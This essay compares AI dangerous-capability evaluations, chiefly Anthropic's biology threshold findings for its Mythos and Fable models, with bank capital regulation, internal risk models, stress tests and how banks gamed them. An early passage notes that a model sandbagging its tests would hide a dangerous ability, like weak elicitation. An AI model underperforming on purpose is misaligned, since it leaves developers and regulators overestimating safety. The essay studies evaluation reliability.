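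A pass lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous by more than half, but about one in thirteen models that pass is still dangerous.

Now suppose that weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%, perhaps because the testers gave the model poor tools. The test then misses 120 of the 200 dangerous models:

120 ÷ (120 + 720) = 14.3%

A pass looks the same whether the test detects 70% of dangerous models or only 40%. A developer that assumes 70% when the true rate is 40% will think the remaining risk is about half of what it is. Sandbagging would have the same effect as weak elicitation. Passing even the weaker test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 14.3%, so the developer's mistake is overestimating the test rather than running it.

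A pass also gives less assurance when the model is more capable. If there is a 50% chance before testing that the model has the ability, a pass on the better test still leaves a 25% chance. A developer that gives each new generation the same test and keeps getting the same result should therefore become less confident with each generation that its model lacks the ability. Developers can't calculate these chances with any precision, because they would need to try the test on models they already know to be dangerous.

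### Two banks that passed

Northern Rock was a British mortgage lender that got much of its funding from financial markets instead of savers. *The Run on the Rock* (2008), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, describes how the bank's supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, approved its use of internal models on 29 June 2007. The models gave its mortgages lower risk weights, so the bank appeared to have surplus capital. On 25 July it announced a 30.3% increase in its interim dividend. In August the markets it depended on stopped lending, and on 14 September customers queued to withdraw their savings.

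The supervisor's approval lowered the capital that Northern Rock had to hold against losses on its loans. It did not establish that the bank could keep borrowing, and losing access to funding turned out to be the immediate danger. The bank's managers nevertheless treated the lower requirement as a reason to pay a larger dividend, which is unusually clear evidence that a favourable measurement changed a bank's conduct. The evidence that the assurance caused the collapse is much weaker, because the bank cancelled the dividend after the run and would have lost its market funding anyway.

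Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed a Europe-wide stress test in July 2011. The European Banking Authority's results put its core capital at 10.4% of risk-weighted assets in the adverse scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. That October, the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to rescue it. Dexia also relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and the stress test included higher borrowing costs but did not examine whether a bank could still borrow at all. It is harder than with Northern Rock to show that anyone took more risk because the bank had passed.

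Two failures prove little, since many banks passed the same checks and survived. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, compared how well two measures of capital separated banks that later failed from those that survived. The sample was about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. One measure was capital divided by risk-weighted assets, and the other was the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for risk.

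The two measures can rank banks in opposite orders. Suppose that two banks each have assets of 100. One has capital of 4 and an average risk weight of 25%, and the other has capital of 6 and an average risk weight of 50%:

| | Risk-weighted ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capital 4, risk weight 25% | 4 ÷ 25 = 16% | 4 ÷ 100 = 4% |
| Capital 6, risk weight 50% | 6 ÷ 50 = 12% | 6 ÷ 100 = 6% |

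Haldane and Madouros found that the leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure among these banks and the risk-weighted ratio was not. A large bank's high risk-weighted ratio was therefore poor evidence that it would survive. The comparison covers only one crisis, though, and many of the banks had faced no binding limit on leverage before it. They had less reason to manipulate the leverage ratio, so it might have predicted failure less well if regulators had relied on it.

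### What Anthropic's biology findings rest on

Anthropic has repeatedly judged its strongest models to be below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but close to it, and called this conclusion "much less clear and obvious" than it had been for earlier models.

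The strongest single piece of evidence that a threshold had been crossed came from a harmless exercise. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

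On the other side, Anthropic cited the model's lack of original ideas and its poor strategic judgement. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also listed as a limitation that it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory. The observed failures are evidence that the model lacks something a leading specialist has. Because the untested designs might work, they support only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown the model to be above the threshold.

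In September, Anthropic repeated the rice exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two teams that included a specialist and three that did not. The teams with a specialist did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell which teams those were. With so few teams, a single strong or weak biologist can reverse the result, so neither exercise establishes how far the model can replace a specialist.

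The expert panels were small too. Three chemists rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4, the score for world-leading expertise. These ratings support the company's conclusion, but they come from only a few people, who disagree widely.

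Most of these experts also worked with an earlier version of the model that had no safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final model's. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so it stood by its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence. As in the detection example, testing a weaker version makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability.

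One automated test may also have understated Mythos 5.1's ability. In the test, a model predicts and designs RNA sequences, with limits of two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, twice as many tokens and reports from another model's earlier attempts. An attacker with time and money could also build on earlier attempts.

Other automated results looked alarming. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the human expert average, and on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks it exceeded the score the company had set for notable ability. These scores fall in the zone of ambiguity that Anthropic had described. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found the same problem in other developers' biology tests, which leave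 out much of the practical work and don't account for the need for laboratories and equipment.

Ho and Berg were writing about a lower threshold, which covers help to amateurs, and thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Their point matters even more now because the "not crossed" finding for the Mythos models rests on experts' views about what the models still do badly. Such findings used to rest on low scores, which are fairly easy to interpret. Outsiders also have less help checking the finding about biology than the one about automated research. The documentation for Mythos 5.1 includes METR's own conclusions about automated research but no comparable outside conclusion about biology.

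Anthropic made the same finding for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In the passages he quotes, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although graders thought reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden advance beforehand. Anthropic had put Mythos 5 near the threshold in June, and two further versions have since improved on it. Even if each improvement was modest, a few can be enough to cross a threshold that was already close.

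### Below the threshold, but still helpful to attackers

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledges in its August risk report that its models may give relevant attackers significant help without meeting the new definition. Anyone who still has the old definition in mind would be falsely reassured to hear that the threshold has not been crossed.

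ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, notes that Anthropic presents the new wording as a clarification. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the wording covers replacing experts but leaves out other ways a model could help with novel weapons. He has a point, since a model could make an existing team of experts much faster without replacing any of them. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up such teams and materially raise their chances of success. The narrower definition may be easier to apply, but it makes a finding of "not crossed" less reassuring.

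### A null result from the laboratory

Trials in real laboratories avoid some of the problems with written tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

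The trial suggests that AI models can score well on written tests without making beginners competent in the laboratory. By mid-2025, models were already outscoring expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the trial is evidence against treating such scores as proof of danger.

The trial's result is compatible with AI causing slight harm, having no effect or helping substantially. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

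The trial is also a poor guide to current models. The best score Ho and Berg reported on the virology test in June 2025 was 43.8%, and Mythos 5 reached 56% a year later. The trial did not test whether AI can help experts make something new, which is what Anthropic's higher threshold concerns, so it is not evidence that the Mythos models are below that threshold.

### Does anyone relax after a pass?

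Northern Rock planned to pay out more within a month of its supervisor's approval. For AI, the evidence of a similar response is thin.

Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is the same model with stronger safeguards, which pass certain requests to a less capable Opus model. At launch, they stopped almost all questions about biology. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its filter rules on the grounds that the filters had blocked too many harmless requests, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic kept its restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology.

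This is not good evidence of false assurance. A filter that blocks nearly everything would need correcting whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* also warned that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. But the company has not said whether it would have made the same change to a model it had placed above the threshold.

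Anthropic's treatment of Opus 5 shows a clearer link between its assessment of a model and the safeguards it applies. Anthropic considers Opus 5 weaker in biology and did not give it the expanded safeguards. By August, Opus 5 was answering the questions that Fable 5 blocked. On the updated virology test, however, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, and Opus 5 scored slightly higher on an older version of the test. Anthropic has other evidence, including its experts' assessments, and may well be right about the difference. If it is wrong, Fable 5's safeguards would send sensitive questions to a model that is about as capable and less protected.

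Customers may also take a below-threshold result as a sign that a model is safe, but no public study appears to measure whether threshold findings change which models they choose or how they use them. The complaints about Fable 5 suggest that users notice when safeguards interfere with their use of a model, but they have little opportunity to discover a danger that a test missed.

The US government acted on its own concerns about Fable 5 rather than relying only on Anthropic's assurances. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, an essay by SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, says officials feared users could get around the safeguards and reach the model's hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. This case concerned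 cyber operations and the strength of safeguards, so it can't show how officials would treat a reassuring finding about biology.

Legislators may create new forms of assurance. SecureBio reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which AI developers could submit their systems to independent experts and earn a seal of approval to show consumers. The seal could improve on developers' own assessments, but it would also condense many doubts into a single mark. No legislature appears to have decided against regulation because a developer reported that its models were below a threshold, though such an influence would be hard to trace.

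### Published doubts and extra safeguards

Anthropic's conduct is a good reply to the charge of false assurance, because the company does not assume that a model is safe when it stays below a threshold. In the Mythos 5 documentation, Anthropic described the risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model, "and with significant uncertainty". It also admitted that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

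A mistaken finding that a model has not crossed a threshold does much less damage when the precautions are in place anyway. Anthropic extended the extra safeguards it had given Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced the same protections for that model, although neither Mythos 5.1 nor Opus 5.5 had crossed the higher threshold. The company's 2025 decision on Opus 4 followed the same pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the public version and an application process for organizations that want the less restricted one.

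The reply is weaker as a defence of thresholds in general. Anthropic added these extra safeguards voluntarily. The "not crossed" findings did not require them, so Anthropic could remove them without reporting any change in the model. The public also knows about Anthropic's doubts only because the company publishes far more about its biology tests than most developers do. Ho and Berg looked at eight developers in 2025 and found no published information on whether four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested their models for biological risks.

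## What did bank regulators try, and did it work?

The Basel Committee first let banks use their own models for trading portfolios in 1996, and regulators have been adding checks since. They often added a check because an earlier one had failed, so the rules now overlap, and it can be hard to tell which one caused an improvement.

### Backtesting

Backtesting means comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened. The committee required it from the start, to catch banks that reported less trading risk than they were taking. A bank compares its last 250 daily VaR figures, at 99%, with each day's result. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches, meaning losses larger than the VaR. Under the original rules, required capital was a multiple of VaR, and the multiplier rose with the number of breaches:

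| Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

At ten breaches, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and can forbid the bank to use it.

With only a year of data, the result depends heavily on chance. If breaches are independent, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more, which brings a penalty. A model that produces breaches at twice the proper rate has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer and avoiding the penalty.

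The penalties also do little more than cancel the gain from understating risk. Suppose that a bank's true VaR is 100 and its returns follow a bell curve. If it reports honestly and stays in the lowest band, it needs capital of 3 × 100 = 300. If it reports 80, it should expect about eight breaches a year, and it will need

3.75 × 80 = 300

which is no more than before. If it reports 90, it has a roughly even chance of staying at four breaches or fewer and needing only 270. If it reports 70, it should expect about 13 breaches, but even the highest multiplier gives only 4 × 70 = 280. At that point, the main deterrent is the threat of losing the model.

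All the banks in Begley and colleagues' study were subject to backtesting, but banks still understated VaR when their capital ran short. The researchers found the understatement using the records that backtesting produced. Backtesting works much less well for loans, because a bank gets about 250 trading results a year but only one annual default rate.

Its main side effect is procyclicality, because the multiplier tends to rise in turbulent markets, as VaR does. After the March 2020 market turmoil, EU lawmakers let supervisors disregard breaches from 2020 and 2021 that did not come from faults in the model. This was a sensible way to avoid forced sales, but it required supervisors to judge what had caused the breaches.

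### Inspecting the models

For loans, supervisors have to examine the models directly. One method is to compare many banks' estimates for the same borrowers, as the Basel Committee did in 2013. EU supervisors now run such comparisons every year and must investigate banks whose estimates are unusually low. The comparisons can identify an outlier, but not an error that most banks share. They also give a bank a reason to move its estimates towards the average, even if the average is wrong.

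The European Central Bank (ECB) went further, carrying out 200 on-site investigations of internal models at 65 large banks between 2016 and 2021 and finding more than 5,800 shortcomings. By its own account, the review added about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets calculated with these models. A 12% increase would raise a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from 50 to 56.

The review changed the numbers, but the size of the increase doesn't measure how much banks had been gaming, because supervisors often require extra capital when a model has too little data or poor documentation, even if its estimates turn out to be right. A better test would compare the revised estimates with later defaults.

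Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig studied the ECB's supervision more directly in *Supranational Supervision*. In 2014 the ECB took over supervising the largest euro-area banks, while national authorities kept the smaller ones. For loans to the same firm, banks under the ECB had to hold more capital than banks under national supervisors. National supervisors had been treating their larger banks leniently, and the ECB removed that advantage. This is good evidence that a supervisor further from the bank can be stricter.

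The study also found drawbacks. Banks' models lost some information about borrowers as the ECB standardized the models, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks outside the ECB's direct supervision. Firms that depended on the affected banks had lower sales and fewer employees as a result.

### Minimum inputs and forbidden models

Regulators have also restricted what banks may estimate. Under the final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, a bank can't use a default probability below 0.05% for a company, even if its model produces a lower figure. For an unsecured company loan, it has to assume it would lose at least 25% of the debt in a default. Banks may no longer estimate this loss for loans to other banks and to large companies, which default too rarely to provide much data.

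Setting a minimum for the default probabilities that banks estimate corrects little understatement if the minimum is too low. In the German study, banks' estimates for the loans that looked safest averaged 0.06%, so a minimum of 0.05% would have raised only the lowest of them and left most of the gap between estimated and actual defaults. A much higher minimum would have corrected more of the understatement, but banks would then have needed the same capital for many borrowers whose risks differed.

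The committee gave up on internal models altogether for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and similar events. Banks had been estimating the size of a loss expected only once in a thousand years, often from a decade or less of data. Two reasonable models could give very different answers, and it would have taken too long to collect enough data to tell which was better.

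Under the replacement formula, required capital depends on a bank's size and income, and national regulators can choose whether to count its past losses. The EU and the UK chose not to. Banks there can no longer reduce the requirement by adjusting a model, but two banks with the same size and income need the same capital even if one has a long history of fraud and the other has none.

### A limit that ignores risk weights

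Backstops limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own model, without trying to correct the model. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total assets and certain other commitments, regardless of risk. A loan of 100 with a risk weight of 25% needs capital of 2 under an 8% risk-based requirement, but 3 under the leverage ratio. If a bank's whole portfolio looks like this, the bank gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further.

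One argument for this backstop is the finding that leverage predicted which large banks failed in the financial crisis better than risk-weighted capital did. Its weakness is that a bank bound by it needs the same capital for a safe asset as for a risky one. For example, a bank with capital of 3 and 100 in government bonds with a risk weight of zero could replace all the bonds with loans at a risk weight of 30%. It would earn more and take more risk, but it wouldn't need more capital, because the risk-based requirement for those loans is 2.4 (8% of 30). Once the average risk weight passed 37.5% (3 ÷ 8%), the risk-based requirement would exceed 3 and the bank would need more capital.

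Dong Beom Choi, Michael Holcomb and Donald Morgan found this shift among the largest American banks after regulators finalized a stricter leverage rule in 2014. Compared with similar banks outside the rule, those covered by it moved into riskier securities with higher yields, starting years before it took effect. However, the researchers found no evidence that the banks became riskier overall. In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found that European banks close to the limit took somewhat more risk, but that the extra capital more than made up for it.

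Banks can also game the leverage ratio by temporarily shrinking. *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, examines individual transactions in the European repo market, where banks borrow and lend cash against securities. Banks cut these trades sharply around regulatory reporting dates, mainly because of the leverage ratio and extra requirements for the largest global banks. Total assets are harder to disguise than a default probability, but a bank can still reduce them for a few days. Requiring banks to report an average over the whole quarter would remove most of the benefit.

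Critics also complain that the ratio discourages banks from holding very safe assets, including the government bonds that other investors need to sell in a crisis. In late 2025, American regulators relaxed the stricter version that applies to the largest banks. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the additional room to hold more Treasury bonds. The critics would expect this, but Bowman is responsible for the policy, and banks that hold more Treasuries in a calm market may not buy them in a panic.

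### The output floor

The output floor is a backstop that keeps some sensitivity to risk. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its internal models and once with the regulator's standardized risk weights, and cannot go below 72.5% of the standardized figure. Suppose that a bank's models give 50 and the standardized method gives 100:

floor = 72.5% × 100 = 72.5

The bank has to use 72.5 instead of 50. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 5.8 instead of 4.

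Lowering the modelled figure from 50 to 40 would no longer save this bank any capital. A bank whose models give 90 can still save capital by lowering its estimates, but only until it reaches 72.5. The floor limits the damage from understated risk but doesn't prevent banks from understating it. It also applies equally to a bank that has understated its risk and one whose loans really are that safe.

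A bank at the floor has the same, though weaker, incentive as one bound by the leverage ratio. If two companies have the same standardized risk weight, lending to the riskier one needs no more capital. The bank compares totals rather than individual loans, so it can also offset very low risk estimates in one portfolio with high estimates in another.

The EU has softened its floor in a way that partly lets the models back in. Most European companies have no credit rating, and the standardized risk weight for a loan to such a company is normally 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating its floor may use 65% instead if its own model puts the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. If all of the example bank's loans qualify, its standardized figure falls from 100 to 65, and the floor becomes

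72.5% × 65 = 47.1

This is below the modelled figure of 50, so the floor no longer has an effect. The concession has a reasonable purpose, because a flat 100% would overstate the risk of many sound companies. But a bank now benefits from keeping an estimate just under 0.5%, and the floor depends on the estimates it was meant to constrain.

Australia has applied the full 72.5% floor since January 2023, while the EU is phasing it in and the UK plans to do the same. The floor raises capital requirements for banks with very low modelled risk, but it is still unclear how much it changes their lending or chance of failure.

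### Banks gamed the simple rules too

Banks found ways around Basel I, which used only fixed risk weights, so banning internal models and returning to fixed weights might not stop banks from gaming the rules. Under Basel I, every ordinary company loan needed the same capital, while a guarantee lasting less than a year could need little or none.

Banks exploited that difference by setting up separate companies called conduits, which bought loans and other assets and paid for them by selling short-term debt to investors. The bank promised to repay the investors if the conduit could not. Keeping the loans itself would have required the bank to hold capital equal to 8% of their value. By moving them to a conduit and renewing a short-term guarantee each year, the bank avoided most of that requirement but kept most of the risk.

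Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez documented the result in *Securitization without risk transfer*. Banks had used conduits to finance assets worth $1.3 trillion. Banks with less capital were more likely to structure their guarantees in ways that reduced their capital requirements. When investors refused to renew the conduits' debt in 2007, the banks bore nearly all the losses.

A bank can game fixed weights by choosing assets that are riskier than their regulatory category implies. A bank with an internal model can also change the risk estimate itself. Using both methods makes gaming harder, because a trick that lowers one capital requirement may not lower the other. But it also makes the rules more complicated, and banks can still look for assets for which both methods require too little capital.

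### Saving capital for bad times

These limits do little to reduce procyclicality, so regulators introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. When credit is growing quickly, they can require banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and cancel the requirement when a crisis begins.

Spain provides the strongest evidence that building a buffer in advance can help. From 2000, it required banks to set aside provisions in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena and colleagues compared lending by banks that the rule affected to different degrees. In the crisis, each additional percentage point of buffer increased credit to firms by about 9 percentage points and employment at those firms by about 6. But when regulators tightened the rule in good times, some lending moved to less affected banks, which took on more risk.

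The pandemic was the first broad test of releasing the newer buffer. In March 2020, the Bank of England cut its rate from 1% to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero. But the remedy depends on regulators raising the rate during a boom. Many other countries had kept it at zero through the preceding years of growth, so they had no buffer to release when the crisis began.

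The effect of the releases is hard to measure because governments were guaranteeing loans and central banks were providing cheap funding at the same time. *Caution: do not cross!*, a study by Cyril Couaillier, Marco Lo Duca and colleagues, offers indirect evidence. Euro-area banks are supposed to use their other buffers in a downturn, but the study found that banks with little capital above those buffers cut lending compared with other banks, even after accounting for government support. Fiordelisi and colleagues found the same pattern. If banks avoid using a buffer while it is formally required, it makes sense for regulators to cancel the requirement openly.

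Since the pandemic, more regulators have decided to keep the buffer above zero in ordinary times. The UK treats 2% as its normal rate. This policy relies less on regulators spotting a boom as it happens, but banks have to hold the extra capital even when there is no boom.

Regulators also reduced procyclicality by calibrating risk measures to a past crisis. In the earlier example, five funds each held 100 million when volatility was 1% and had to sell half when it reached 2%. If the limit had assumed 2% volatility all along, each fund would have held 50 million from the start, and the news would not have forced any of them to sell. The drawback is that the funds can hold only half as much in calm markets.

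After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a stressed VaR, based on a year of severe losses, to the ordinary one. If the two count equally, doubling current volatility raises the requirement in the example by a third instead of doubling it:

before: 1% + 2% = 3%

after: 2% + 2% = 4%

In the committee's trial calculations, the reforms that included stressed VaR more than tripled the average capital requirement for trading risk. The final rules use stressed conditions throughout and replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. This should reduce forced sales, but there is less evidence than for Spain's provisions, because the new requirement applied to most large trading banks at about the same time, leaving few unaffected banks to compare them with.

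### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined crisis, so regulators can examine dangers that do not appear in recent data. The United States first used one on its largest banks in 2009, when investors no longer trusted the losses banks reported. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, describes the exercise in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Regulators projected each bank's losses in a deeper recession than forecasters expected and found that 10 of 19 banks needed a total of $75 billion in new capital. Within six months, nine of the ten had found private sources for theirs.

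The published results helped restore confidence, but the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately. Without that promise, revealing that banks were short of capital might have made the panic worse.

The Federal Reserve then made the test annual and, in 2020, linked it to required capital. A bank's extra buffer now depends on how far its capital ratio falls in the test, plus a year of planned dividends. The scenario is partly countercyclical, because unemployment normally has to peak at 10% or more. If unemployment starts at 4%, it must rise by at least 6 percentage points, so a long boom is less likely to produce a reassuring result.

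Large American banks have raised their main risk-based capital ratio from about 5% to 12% or more since the crisis. Barr credits the tests with part of this increase, and they probably did contribute, but regulators raised other requirements over the same years.

In European stress tests, regulators set the scenario and banks estimate their losses with their own models, under common constraints. The ECB (2019) acknowledged that this may encourage banks to game the tests, but argued that intensive checks by supervisors can correct the results. It also presented evidence that taking part in the tests reduces banks' risk-taking.

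*Modeling your stress away* found that the gaming concern was justified. It split the change in projected credit losses between the 2014 and 2016 tests into the part caused by banks' loans and the scenarios and the part caused by changes in the models. Model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under unchanged models. The pattern was stronger at banks that relied more on internal models for their capital requirements. At banks with larger model-driven reductions, share prices rose more, but so did the cost of insuring against the bank's default. This suggests investors expected these banks to get lower capital requirements but did not believe their loans had become safer.

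### Should banks see the test in advance?

For years, the Federal Reserve described its own models in some detail but did not publish them in full. *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (Federal Reserve, 2019) gives three reasons for this. Banks could use the details to improve their results without reducing their risks. They might all buy the assets that the models treated most favourably, so a shock to those assets would hit them all at once. They might also copy the official models and stop looking for risks independently, an outcome the document calls a "model monoculture".

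Bank trade groups sued in December 2024, arguing that rules that determine banks' capital requirements should be open to public comment. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed publishing the models, the framework for designing scenarios and the scenarios. In a supporting statement, the Federal Reserve (2025) argued that secrecy makes it hard for banks to plan and, because outsiders can't find mistakes, may leave requirements out of line with actual risks. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, also expects publication to bring considerable benefits and few drawbacks. Its members would gain from lower or more predictable requirements, but the argument could still be right, since a secret model can contain errors in either direction.

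Barr voted against the proposal, which he compared to handing out the questions before a test. He says some banks gamed the stress test in the late 2010s by buying financial contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were short-term, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but offered little lasting protection, because renewing them in a real downturn would have become far too expensive.

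The example complicates the case for both secrecy and publication. Keeping the full models secret had not prevented gaming, because banks needed only a rough idea of the scenario. Supervisors eventually dealt with the contracts through their ordinary reviews, which suggests that a published test could work if supervisors can still reject such tricks. But full publication would let banks find many smaller weaknesses that are harder to spot.

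The best historical evidence on publishing a regulator's stress test comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed or held about $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt by 2008. Congress had required their regulator to base a capital requirement on a stress test that anyone with the data could reproduce. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, explains why the test failed. The regulator published every equation and estimate, but it fitted its default model to mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it while the rule was in force, from 2002 to 2008. Both companies met the requirement in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took them over, and it eventually provided them with $187.5 billion.

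During the crisis, mortgage defaults were four to five times as high as the model predicted. The researchers reconstructed the test and found that regular updates and standard additional information, such as credit scores, would have revealed a shortage of capital about a year before the takeover. The improved test would have revealed the shortage almost two years before if it had also used the actual fall in house prices. The official scenario had a fall of 11% instead of 18%, and prices in it rose for the first ten quarters. It also left out new mortgages, although more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

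Publishing the model contributed to the failure mainly by making the model hard to change. Frame and colleagues also think that publication turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management. But they describe a weak regulator, short of money and facing two politically powerful companies, so publication was not the only cause. The case shows how a published test can become outdated, but it is weaker evidence that the companies studied the model and deliberately exploited its gaps.

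Evidence from Europe also weakens the case that a common test makes banks more alike. Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj (2025), in *Gaming the test?*, compared banks in the 2021 and 2023 European tests with similar banks outside them. Tested banks made their capital ratios look better before the tests began, and the banks that later got the worst results did this most. Yet the tested banks' portfolios became less similar and remained so afterwards. European banks use their own models, however, so the result may not apply if every American bank can optimize against the same published model.

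On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted 6 to 1 to adopt its final stress test changes. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve will ask for public comments each year and average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging begins in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects it to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level.

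If results vary independently from year to year, averaging two years' results halves the typical annual change. But averaging also delays the full effect of a bad result. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 7% of risk-weighted assets, the average rises only to 5% in the first year.

Whether the new models are weaker is disputed. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr calculated that changes to three of them would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of that increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on banks' own estimates and gives them a reason to be optimistic. He also expects banks to object only to the parts of the models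 that raise their requirements, so each round of comments could lower capital a little more.

Barr would prefer that the Federal Reserve stop using the test to set capital automatically. It would raise the ordinary requirements to compensate and use the test to look for weaknesses, changing the scenarios as it liked. Banks would have less reason to game a test that did not determine their capital. But the ordinary requirements would fit each bank less closely, although supervisors could still impose extra capital in exceptional cases.

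### Where the final rules stand

The Basel Committee can only agree standards, which each country then has to put into law. It originally wanted the final Basel III rules to start in 2022. At the beginning of December 2026, they stood as follows:

| | Main rules | Output floor | Trading risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force since January 2025 | 55% in 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Postponed to January 2027 |
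| UK | Due in January 2027 | 60% in 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 | Due in January 2027, with internal models a year later |
| US | Not final | Existing law already makes large banks meet the standardized requirement in full | Not final |

The bank with modelled assets of 50 and standardized assets of 100 would therefore have to use 55 in the EU in 2026 but could still use 50 in the UK. Until the end of 2029, the EU also limits the increase caused by the floor to 25%, which means this bank would have to use at most 62.5.

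American regulators proposed strict capital rules in 2023, and banks fought them hard. In March 2026, the regulators withdrew that plan and issued three new proposals, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) noted in May that the proposals gave banks no deadline for complying. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to finalize the rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

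The EU postponed its trading rules twice so that its banks would not face stricter requirements than American banks, and the UK cited uncertainty about American plans as a reason for its own delay. An international standard was supposed to stop countries from loosening rules to stay competitive, but it could not do so while each country was free to wait for the others.

### How strong is the evidence?

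Capital buffers built in advance have the best evidence, because the Spanish researchers could follow lending to individual firms through a full boom and bust. Outside inspection also has good support. Under the ECB, banks had to hold more capital for loans to the same firms, though this does not prove that their estimates became more accurate. Two studies found that banks responded to the leverage ratio by taking more risk, but neither found that this cancelled the benefit of the extra capital.

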